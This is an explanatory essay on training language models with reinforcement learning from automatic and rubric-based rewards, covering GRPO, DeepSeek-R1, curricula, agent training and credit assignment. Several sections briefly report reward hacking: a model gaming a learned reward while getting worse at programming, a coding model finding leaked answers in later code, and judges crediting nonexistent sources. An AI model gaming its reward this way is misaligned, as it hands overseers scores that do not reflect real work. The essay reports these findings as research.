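A round of training begins with a batch of problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning before answering. The program usually scores an attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above the average for that problem, and less likely if it scored below. The next round starts from the updated model.

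A common algorithm for this is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It gives each attempt a weight

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of all the attempts at that problem, and s is their standard deviation. The weight multiplies the update for every token in the attempt. If three of eight attempts are right, m is 0.375 and s is 0.484, so each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77.

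| Right attempts out of eight | Weight of each right attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO often needs far more attempts per problem than RLHF with a reward model, because GRPO compares attempts only with each other.

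Dividing by s can magnify trivial differences in reward. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but the developer also gives a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting and one attempt earns it. That attempt gets a weight of +2.65, the same as a lone correct solution would get. The programming company Cursor left out the division for this reason when it trained its coding model, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

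### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model trained this way, but OpenAI published few details. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the first full account of a large success. DeepSeek's researchers took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual stage of imitating example answers. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and rewarded it for correct answers and for presenting its reasoning and answer in a set format. They did not reward individual steps of reasoning.

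The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. Each of its 10,400 updates used 512 attempts. The total was 5.3 million attempts, about 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. Training took 198 hours on 512 processors, which would have cost about $202,000 to rent.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of those questions may have been in the pretraining data, which ran to July 2024. But on a Chinese competition held after that date, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same pretrained model, scored 43.2%. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

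The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens. When the researchers raised the limit per attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 late in training, both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The model had learned to check and revise its work, although its reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

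DeepSeek's comparison of two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, helps explain how one reward could train so many tokens. On a mathematics benchmark, PPO with its default settings did considerably worse than GRPO. PPO relies partly on its value function's predictions, and a setting called λ controls how quickly the actual result loses its direct influence on earlier tokens. At the default of 0.95, the result's direct weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the training signal for earlier tokens comes almost entirely from the predictions. These predictions are unreliable because the model may later contradict what it has written. When the researchers set λ to 1, which kept the result's full influence, PPO nearly matched GRPO. Here, the crude method of giving every token the same credit worked better than dividing the credit according to poor predictions.

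The starting model also had to succeed sometimes. If it had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably lower, but training still had plenty of successes to reinforce. DeepSeek's researchers credit pretraining on large amounts of mathematics and code for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions.

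DeepSeek also used a much less accurate reward, and the comparison suggests that accuracy mattered more than frequency. To make the final model, R1, more helpful in general conversation, the researchers trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with another language model choosing the better answer in each pair. This reward also came once per answer, but the researchers used it only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates because longer training could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. Training with the automatic checks had worked for 10,400 updates, but the tasks differed too, so this is not a controlled experiment.

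### Building up to longer problems

R1-Zero could already solve some of its problems before training. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could start with problems it usually solved and work up to ones it almost never did. The study joined primary-school arithmetic problems into chains in which each answer became part of the next question. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that, and the money a girl still needs for the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter. The model got a reward only for the last answer.

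The model had three billion parameters. It trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table shows the percentage of chains that it solved after different kinds of training. All the trained versions used the same amount of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
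| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths, mixed at random | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on chains of five alone failed, as expected when only 3.6% of attempts earn a reward. Training on gradually longer chains, with the same kind of reward, nearly tripled the score on chains of five. The model also improved on harder problems it had not trained on, with its score on the 2024 AIME rising from 5.1% to 10.5%.

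Training on shorter tasks first can make success on long ones frequent enough to learn from. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If it first learns to get each of the first 19 steps right 99% of the time, and still gets the last one right half the time, it completes the task in 41% of attempts. A single reward at the end is then enough for it to learn the last step. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues prove that training directly on full-length tasks requires a number of attempts per update that grows exponentially with task length. If tasks are lengthened gradually, the number grows only in proportion to length, as it does with a reward for every step. The proof assumes that each added step requires its own separate skill and that the model doesn't forget earlier skills.

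Accuracy can also fall faster on longer problems than simple multiplication suggests. A model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 68.5% of pairs if its errors are independent, but this one solved only 35.1%. The researchers think that long problems require skills that short ones do not teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results. A developer therefore needs some long tasks, but perhaps not many. In another experiment, training sets with mostly short chains worked about as well as evenly balanced ones, although training on them took more computation.

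The best version still failed more than 90% of chains of five, even though each prompt listed the steps in order. A scientist also has to work out the steps. The experiment shows how to extend a skill to longer tasks when the developer can make shorter versions of those tasks, which is much easier for arithmetic than for a research project.

### Does training add abilities?

If RLVR only makes a model more consistent at what it can already do, it will not help with tasks that the starting model never solves. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Some earlier studies found that the original model matched the trained one when given enough attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

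Motwani and colleagues found that training on single problems followed this pattern, but training on gradually longer chains of problems did not. Their model stayed well ahead of the original on chains of six to eight problems, even with 128 attempts. They conclude that it learned new abilities, but the original model may already have been able to find these solutions on rare occasions. A solution it finds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 12% chance of appearing in 128. Making such a solution common is still real progress, because training can make almost no use of one that rare.

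Cursor found something similar in a much larger model, Composer 2. During reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both improved, so it had become more consistent and could also solve a wider range of tasks.

### Agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools has to respond to events it does not control, such as a failed command or an unexpected search result. In 2025, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* argued that people struggle to provide good demonstrations of long tasks like these, and that models trained to imitate demonstrations cope badly when the tools change. The company instead trained a single model by reinforcement learning on whole tasks.

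In mid-2025, *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that training models on the final results of very long tasks would require major discoveries. It argued that developers were training models on the separate skills in a long task, and that the models' ability to keep working on such tasks came from prompting and from letting them run longer.

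Composer 2 is good evidence that final rewards can train at least moderately long behaviour. Cursor trained it in realistic programming sessions, where hard tasks may take hundreds of tool calls. When a session outgrows the model's context window (the text it can take in at once), the model writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to every token in the session, including the summaries. A summary that leaves out something important tends to come before a failure, so training makes such summaries less likely. Cursor found that the model made fewer errors this way than when it summarised in response to a separate prompt.

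The reward depended on whether the attempt passed, how concise the code was and whether it followed good engineering practice. Cursor also added rewards for communication and coding style. When the staff noticed unwanted behaviour, such as long reasoning in code comments, they sometimes changed the rewards. People therefore still judged the model's behaviour, but they looked for patterns instead of scoring every attempt.

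Several other developers have used similar methods. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training in more than 10,000 software environments with automatic checks, as well as on search and command-line tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, trained separate versions of a model for areas such as search, office work and tool use, with an automatic verifier scoring the outcomes. It then merged these versions into one model. After further training on demonstrations, the merged model came first or second among five open models on most tests of coding and tool use. Pretraining and demonstrations also contributed to that result, so it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than a comparison of the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

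Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on a small scale in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*. Their agent handled simulated requests from a shop's customers. In a single preliminary run, its average reward on test tasks rose from 0.25 early in training to 0.44 later.

*ProCredit* (2026) describes a single final reward as the standard way to train models on long tasks that use tools. It found that rewarding verified progress along the way improved results, by 4.1 percentage points for a model with four billion parameters. More frequent rewards can therefore help, although models can learn without them.

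Training on long interactions can also become unstable. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes earlier work in which the model's attempts became too alike, so their rewards hardly differed and GRPO had little to compare. One remedy was to increase the number of interactions gradually, as Motwani and colleagues did with the length of their chains. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) adds that most of what researchers know about training agents comes from tasks with only a few steps.

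### How long are the episodes?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how long the training episodes are for their strongest models. Interconnects estimated in mid-2025 that training on mathematics and code used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and reported that people were discussing tasks of one million to 100 million tokens.

Developers of open models have published some figures on the length of training attempts. R1-Zero had a limit of 65,536 tokens per attempt and no tools. *Li²SAO* (2026) allowed a coding agent 300 turns or one hour, whichever ran out first. The entire reinforcement learning stage for K2-Horizon's largest model took 4.7 days and included many successive rounds, so a typical attempt must have been far shorter.

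Models can work for much longer than this after training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model designing a small chip in a single autonomous run of 48 hours. Its training episodes may all have been shorter, since a model can learn reliable habits in short episodes and keep applying them. METR's time horizon is a third quantity, which measures how long a task would take a person.

Published figures show successful training on episodes with tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of actions and lasting up to about an hour, but not on episodes that last for weeks. Developers may have used much longer episodes in private, though outsiders can't tell how well that worked.

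### The market for tasks

RLVR has moved much of the human work from judging attempts to building tasks. A task needs instructions, an environment in which the model can act and a grader that scores the result. The environment might be a folder of code or a copy of a shopping website. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry that builds and uses these environments.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and complicated programming tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. According to a 2025 press report, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks.

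When a task has a reliable automatic grader, using it can be much cheaper than collecting human feedback. An expert might need four hours to compare two long attempts, whereas a good test written in the same time can grade every later attempt at that task. The computation to run the attempts still costs about $2,400 per task, by one estimate.

Developers also choose tasks the model can already do occasionally. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success, compared with 15% for a group of eight. As the model improves, it begins to solve tasks that were too hard before, and developers may drop tasks it solves about 70% of the time. RLVR's success therefore depends partly on this selection and does not show that a model can learn any task with an accurate final reward.

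Automatic checks are also not always accurate. The interviewees' most consistent concern was reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the solution in a later version of the code that the developer forgot to remove. The program then passes its tests, but the model has learned to look for leaked answers. Builders often need many rounds of revision to close such loopholes.

### Scoring work against written criteria

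Much useful work has no answer key. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), head of applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, gives the examples of writing a report and handling a customer's refund. Developers can have a language model judge such work against a rubric, a list of written criteria.

Suppose a company wants a report on the market for electric bicycles. An expert writes a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the report names the three largest manufacturers and whether it gives a source for every sales figure. If the judge finds that an attempt meets seven of them, the reward is 0.7, so attempts can earn partial credit even when none fully succeeds.

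Rubrics fall between RLHF and RLVR. As in RLHF, a person decides what counts as good work, but only once per task, in advance. Scoring is then automatic, as in RLVR, but it depends on a model's judgement. A report could meet all ten criteria and still reach a foolish conclusion. It could also get credit for citing a source that does not exist, because the scoring model never looked it up. Training will tend to exploit such gaps, just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

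Brown suggests writing the judge's criteria after the attempts are finished, by having several models study them and turn the faults they agree on into questions for the judge. In Brown's experience, model judges are often good at recognising reward hacking that would be obvious to a person. That is useful for ordinary office work, but less reassuring for advanced research, where a person might not notice the hacking either.

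Another of Brown's techniques needs no judge because it starts from finished work. A developer can take a completed change to a program, remove part of it and ask the model to recreate that part. Since somebody has already solved the problem, the developer knows that a solution exists and can test for it. This can turn a large body of past human work into training tasks, but it doesn't work for problems that nobody has solved.

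### Is RLVR the method in dispute?

R1-Zero's training was not RLHF, because no humans judged its attempts. It was not quite HFDT either, because Cotra treated training on automatic rewards alone as a separate approach. The full recipe for R1 is closer to HFDT, since it combined automatic checks with a learned measure of helpfulness, although the preferences used to train that measure came from a language model. Composer 2 is closer still. It was rewarded for working code, style and communication, and staff adjusted these rewards as they watched the model's behaviour.

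Developers have trained strong models with one reward after thousands of tokens or after a long session with tools. Because HFDT allowed automatic rewards from the start, these results count against the student's objection to it. The student thought sparse rewards would require a major breakthrough, but the algorithms were fairly small changes to existing ones, and GRPO is in some ways simpler than the PPO that trained InstructGPT. Much of the rest of the improvement came from better starting models and far more attempts.

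The results are much weaker evidence that human feedback can train models on long tasks, because nearly all the successes relied on checks that were more accurate than human judgements and could score millions of attempts. DeepSeek's researchers left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because correctness was hard to determine, and they called scaling up reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward. Software can now check proofs written in a formal language, but no such software can determine whether a hypothesis is worth two years of a laboratory's time.

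Even a perfectly accurate check has to be quick enough to repeat. DeepSeek did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because running the tests took too long. Later developers avoided much of this delay by letting training continue while slow attempts were still running. Laboratory work is a harder case because a single experiment can take months, whereas each of R1-Zero's 650 successive rounds of attempts took about 18 minutes.

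## Can feedback on long tasks be made more frequent?

A company that cannot wait months for the result of each attempt can split the task into parts that people can judge quickly, reward individual steps, or work out afterwards which steps deserve credit for the result. It can also start with short attempts and move on to longer ones.

### Splitting the task

Reading a book took OpenAI's contractors more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided most of this work by training GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. If each round cuts the text to a fifth of its length, a 100,000-word novel becomes 20,000 words, then 4,000, 800 and finally 160.

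People wrote and compared summaries at different levels, but they judged each one only against the text the model had just summarised. Such a task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a whole book, so the time spent on about 100,000 examples and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books.

Each summary was also a separate training episode with its own reward, and the quality of the final summary did not affect the rewards for the summaries it was built from. No summary could be longer than 384 tokens. The model therefore learned to summarise books without training on an episode as long as a book.

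The researchers tested it on 40 popular books published in 2020, which were not in its training data. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries were rated 6, and just over 15% were rated 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but human summaries were much better on average.

Training on only the first dozen or so passages of each book, plus the summary that combined them, worked about as well as training on every level. That is encouraging, because those parts take the least work to judge. But it also means feedback at the higher levels added little, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they found that judges agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so mistakes in lower-level summaries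 made later feedback less reliable.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level because errors accumulated. Some facts, such as a clue in a mystery, don't look essential until later. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". A judge given only the same passage might well have approved that summary.

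*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) examines mathematically when feedback on parts of an output is enough. It assumes that people can judge only outputs below a certain length. For example, if an essay makes 20 arguments of 20 sentences each, a judge can assess the 20-point outline or a single argument, but not all 400 sentences. One policy writes the outline, and others turn its points into text.

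Numerical scores for the separate arguments are enough to train the whole system, and the shortfalls in the parts add up instead of multiplying. Comparisons, the usual feedback in RLHF, are not always enough. If a judge compares two versions of argument A, and then two versions of argument B, those comparisons don't show whether A or B contributes more to the essay. More comparisons of the same kind will not help, so the judge must also compare outlines.

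To compare outlines, the judge has to imagine the finished essays. The judge can imagine each point written as well as the model can currently write it, but must then keep track of the model's changing abilities. With this method, the error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. Imagining every point written perfectly is easier, but part of the error falls only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons between arguments, so halving that part takes 16 times as many.

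The proofs assume that people have supplied sub-goals that the system can always reach. They also compare the trained system only with the best system that uses the same sub-goals. A system could therefore meet the guarantee and still do the task badly if people chose the wrong sub-goals. Most people know how to outline an essay, but in research, deciding how to divide up the work is often the hardest step.

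Splitting a task can help even without human judges. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 30 billion frames of NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A high-level policy chose among longer stretches of behaviour, and lower-level policies carried them out. These agents did significantly better than agents with a single policy, and their results improved with scale. The student had found this kind of trend missing, though it is much easier to find in a game than in a laboratory.

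### Rewarding each step

Some tasks don't divide into separate products, but people can still judge their steps. For a maths problem, they can base the reward on whether each line of the solution is correct (a process reward) rather than on the final answer (an outcome reward).

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school problems. For the process rewards, people compared a model's solution with a correct one and marked the first major mistake. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. A process reward model learned from these labels to predict whether the solution was correct so far. An outcome reward model also scored each step, but it learned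 only from final answers, so its score estimated the chance that the solution would end correctly.

With process rewards, the researchers treated each step as its own episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the reward model picked the best, and the model continued from there. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the chosen steps. With outcome rewards, they chose among whole solutions instead. Every trained model in the table also used a reward model to help choose among 96 solutions during the test.

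| Before reinforcement learning | Source of the reward | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Pretraining only | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

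A model rewarded only for its final answer reached many of its correct answers through faulty reasoning, unless it had first been trained to imitate human solutions. After that training, process rewards had no advantage over an outcome reward model. The figures for faulty reasoning are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% counting only errors that both raters found, and 22.8% counting errors that either one found.

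Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason for the similarity. The outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the final results it was trained on. A wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict whether the answer is right also learns to detect wrong steps. On these problems, the final results contained much of the information in the step labels.

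*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reached a different conclusion on harder, competition-style problems. It trained reward models on the same solutions, labeled either step by step or by final answer, and used each model to pick the best of 500 solutions to each problem. Step labels gave clearly better results at every amount of data. This may be because checking only final answers gives credit to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. To allow for this, the researchers also had a large process reward model judge whether each whole solution was correct. These labels worked better than final-answer checks but worse than step labels. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), the reward model trained on step labels reached 78.2% on the MATH test.

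The two results are compatible. Solutions to harder problems can go wrong in more places, so knowing where the mistake happened helps more. The studies also used their reward models differently. Choosing among 500 finished solutions limits how far a model can exploit the reward model's errors, whereas training can teach it to exploit them more and more over thousands of updates.

A step can also be correct without being useful. For example, someone trying to prove a theorem can write many true statements without getting closer to a proof. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that typical reward models may not account for whether an unfinished solution is likely to lead to a correct answer. An outcome reward model does estimate this, but its estimate depends on how well the model that produced the training solutions could finish them.

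DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up for three reasons. First, defining a single step in general reasoning is hard. Second, checking whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels would not scale. Third, using a learned process reward model led to reward hacking, so the model had to be retrained, which complicated the whole system. The researchers still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how *Let's Verify Step by Step* had used them, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

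Later results are mixed. *ProCredit*'s gain of 4.1 percentage points came from rewarding verified progress, which avoids some of DeepSeek's objections. *FACT* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to edit videos and found that PPO with process rewards did about as well as PPO with only a final reward, but worse on a separate set of video tasks (9.7% against 12.3%).

Another way to avoid the objections is to take feedback on each step from the environment's replies. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, did this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The reply "Nothing happens" counts against an action, while a reply such as "You open" or "You pick up" counts in its favour. A series of actions without progress counts against the latest one. The method raises or lowers the return for each step based on these signals. A seven-billion-parameter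 model completed 96.0% of tasks after this training, compared with 83.3% after GRPO.

Most of that gain probably came from the earlier algorithms the method builds on, which already compare individual steps. Two of these reached 92.0% and 94.3% without the new signals. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the new method's success rate was 78.9%, behind another step-based method at 80.3%. The signals can also mislead. For example, an agent looking for a mug gets credit for opening a drawer even when no mug could be inside. Because the method multiplies the existing returns, it cannot help when every attempt has a return of zero.

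### Sharing out the final reward

Some methods keep the single final reward but try to divide it more fairly than GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same credit. One method compares a failed attempt with a successful one.

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPO*, take a successful attempt from the same GRPO group and show it to a copy of the model. The copy then assigns a probability to each step of a failed attempt. If knowing about the success makes a step look more likely, the step was probably sensible. If it makes the step look less likely, the step was probably a mistake. The method measures this with

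Δ = ( ln p(step | history, successful attempt) − ln p(step | history) ) / number of tokens in the step

Suppose a shopping agent finds the right shirt but orders the wrong size. GRPO penalizes the search and the order equally. If Δ is 0.3 for the search and −0.3 for the order, SHARPO gives them penalty weights of about 0.85 and 1.15, so it still penalizes the search, but less than the order.

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this to work. If the copy could perfectly judge how likely each step was among successful attempts, then by Bayes' rule

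p(step | success) / p(step) = P(success after the step) / P(success before it)

The left side is above 1 exactly when the step improves the chance of success. A real model that has seen one successful attempt only approximates this. A good step on a different route to the goal may look like a mistake because the successful agent didn't take it.

After 200 updates of a seven-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 84.9% in ALFWorld, compared with 70.6% for GRPO, and 75.3% in WebShop, compared with 66.2%. These gains are surprisingly large given that the hindsight comparison could change the weight of an average-length step by at most 4% in one version tested and 1% in the other. A separate adjustment, which stops long steps from dominating the update, can change weights by more and may explain part of the gain.

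The GRPO baseline that Huo and colleagues quote for the same starting model scores 83.3% in ALFWorld and 75.0% in WebShop, nearly as high as SHARPO. Training settings differed, so SHARPO may still add something, but the results show that the choice of settings can matter as much as the method of sharing out credit.

SHARPO also needs a success in the group, so it cannot help when every attempt fails.

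*FACT* measures the effect of a step by trying alternatives. Its agents edit long videos into clips of about 30 seconds, and the computer can save and restore the whole project at any stage. The researchers restore a project, try several different actions from the same point, and let the same policy finish each version. An action's credit is

average score if the agent takes this action − average score if the policy chooses freely

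Repeating the same action also helps distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. If an export happens to fail after a useful cut, a method based only on the result will discourage the cut. *FACT* can repeat the cut to show that the export usually works.

Doing this for every decision would take many more runs. An attempt with 20 decisions and three alternatives at each would need 60 more runs to the end, even if each alternative were tried only once. Yan and colleagues therefore test only some decisions and train a network to predict the effects of the rest. They compare its predictions with new trials and reduce the credit where its errors are large. In tests on unfamiliar videos, the network correctly predicted whether an action with a strong effect would help or hurt 92.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a simpler network that predicted the score directly.

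Better attribution improved the videos only slightly. On a five-point scale, a nine-billion-parameter model scored 2.09 before training, 2.11 after GRPO and 2.21 after *FACT*. Human editors' videos averaged 3.20, so *FACT* closed about a tenth of the original gap. On one spreadsheet benchmark, the pass rate was 29.6% with GRPO and 32.3% with *FACT*. On a harder one, models trained with each method solved one task out of 61, the same as before reinforcement learning.

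The method only works where people can restore an earlier state. A video project is easy to copy, but a biologist cannot restore a tissue sample after using it up. The credit a step gets also depends on how well the agent can currently finish the job. An ambitious opening that would work well for a skilled editor may get a low score because the agent doesn't know how to follow it up.

### Lengthening the attempts

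Motwani and colleagues showed with chains of arithmetic problems that a model can work up to longer tasks. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that has to reproduce a published machine-learning paper by reading it, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours and is too long for the model's context window.

The researchers first collected thousands of attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and trained their own 106-billion-parameter model to imitate the good ones. They cut each attempt into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the part where the agent reads the paper, so the task was always in the model's context.

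They then used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours per attempt, later raised to four and then six. When time ran out, another language model judged the code against a detailed rubric and gave partial credit for what had been done. All the pieces of an attempt received the same reward. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the PaperBench benchmark, which covered 20 papers in this study.

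| Stage of training | Score |
|---|---|
| General training in coding, maths and search | 38.6 |
| Imitation of Claude's attempts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Claude itself scored 69.8. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from imitation, and the rest came from reinforcement learning. Imitation also raised the average number of turns per attempt from 115 to 733. The score rose each time the limit on attempt length was raised, but the model had also had more training by then, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer attempts.

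The effect on other tasks was small. The final model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs and completed 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, while the model that had only imitated Claude fixed 304 and completed 7. The final model scored better in some machine-learning competitions and worse in others.

*KLong* is still important evidence about episode length. Six hours is six times the limit that *Li²SAO* set for its coding agent, and the work resembles several steps in the student's research loop. Training improved the model even though the reward came only once per attempt and from an imperfect judge. Waiting remains a serious problem, since 500 rounds of six hours each take 125 days.

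Partial credit makes the time limits possible, because a half-finished reproduction still gets a useful score. But it also means that an agent with a two-hour limit scores higher by writing many simple parts of the code than by starting a five-hour experiment, even if the full task requires that experiment. Later stages have to undo any habits the agent learns from this.

The starting point is also unusually favourable. Someone had already done each piece of research, and an AI system wrote the training rubrics from the paper and its official code. A stronger model could already do much of the task. The first attempt at a new line of research would have neither kind of help.

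### Judging whole conversations

More frequent feedback sometimes causes problems. Chatbot developers have usually rewarded each reply separately, and a reply that looks best on its own may not be best for the conversation. A tutor who immediately gives the answer seems more helpful than one who asks a question, but the student may learn less.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani and colleagues instead compare whole conversations. Training estimates how each turn affects the chance that the finished conversation will win its comparison. If conversations that begin with the tutor's question win 60% of the time and those that begin with the answer win 45%, training makes the question more likely, even though nobody judged the opening turn by itself.

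The method has the current policy compete with itself, in order to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It doesn't assume that every conversation has a fixed score, because judges may prefer conversation A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that. The researchers proved that a simplified version finds the policy it looks for. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, a version for language models did better than standard RLHF. In another simulated setting, where the true reward was known, it did as well as reinforcement learning that used that reward, even though it had only comparisons.

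So a model can learn what to do in each turn from preferences between whole conversations. But this feedback is rarer, and each judgement takes longer because the judge has to read two full conversations. The judge also can't see whether the student remembers the lesson a month later.

### Guessing what progress looks like

Except when someone can test a step's consequences directly, an intermediate reward is a guess about what will lead to success. Bad guesses do not have to change the goal. Suppose Φ is an estimate of how near the task is to completion, and an agent earns the change in Φ at each step. If it goes from 0.2 to 0.5 it earns 0.3, and if it slips back it loses 0.3. Over a whole attempt the increases and decreases add up to

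Φ(end) − Φ(start)

If Φ has the same value at the end of every attempt, this total is the same whatever the agent did along the way. Without discounting, the extra rewards then cannot change which behaviour is best, even if Φ is badly wrong. The agent also cannot collect points by repeatedly opening and closing the same drawer.

But a bad estimate can make the best behaviour much harder to find. An agent that loses reward whenever it takes a route that looks unpromising will rarely follow that route far enough to learn that it works. Training may eventually correct the mistake over millions of attempts, but it may not if each attempt takes so much time or compute that only a few hundred are possible.

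People can make good estimates when they know what a successful attempt looks like. The people who labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues could see a correct solution, SHARPO starts from a successful attempt, and *KLong*'s rubrics came from finished research. For an unsolved problem, judges must rely on experience with other problems. That may be enough when the new problem resembles the old ones, as much of everyday research does. When it doesn't, step rewards will favour the approaches that judges already find promising, and nobody can check those judgements until somebody solves the problem.

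## Can systems trained this way carry out a whole research project?

By late 2026, AI systems could complete many research tasks that would take a skilled person days, but people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. In the 2022 objection, the student thought five of the ten steps would need breakthroughs: generating hypotheses, devising experiments, judging proposed experiments, using the results to choose between hypotheses, and judging the finished paper. Models now do some of this well when a quick test can show which ideas work, but their results are much weaker when the only test is an expert's opinion.

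### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and records how long they take. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

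P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human working time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 40 hours and β is 1. The model then completes half of 40-hour tasks, 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. Anyone who needs it to succeed four times in five should therefore think of it as a ten-hour model.

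The horizon measures how long a task takes people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Research is also long in this sense, because later steps depend on what was learned in earlier ones.

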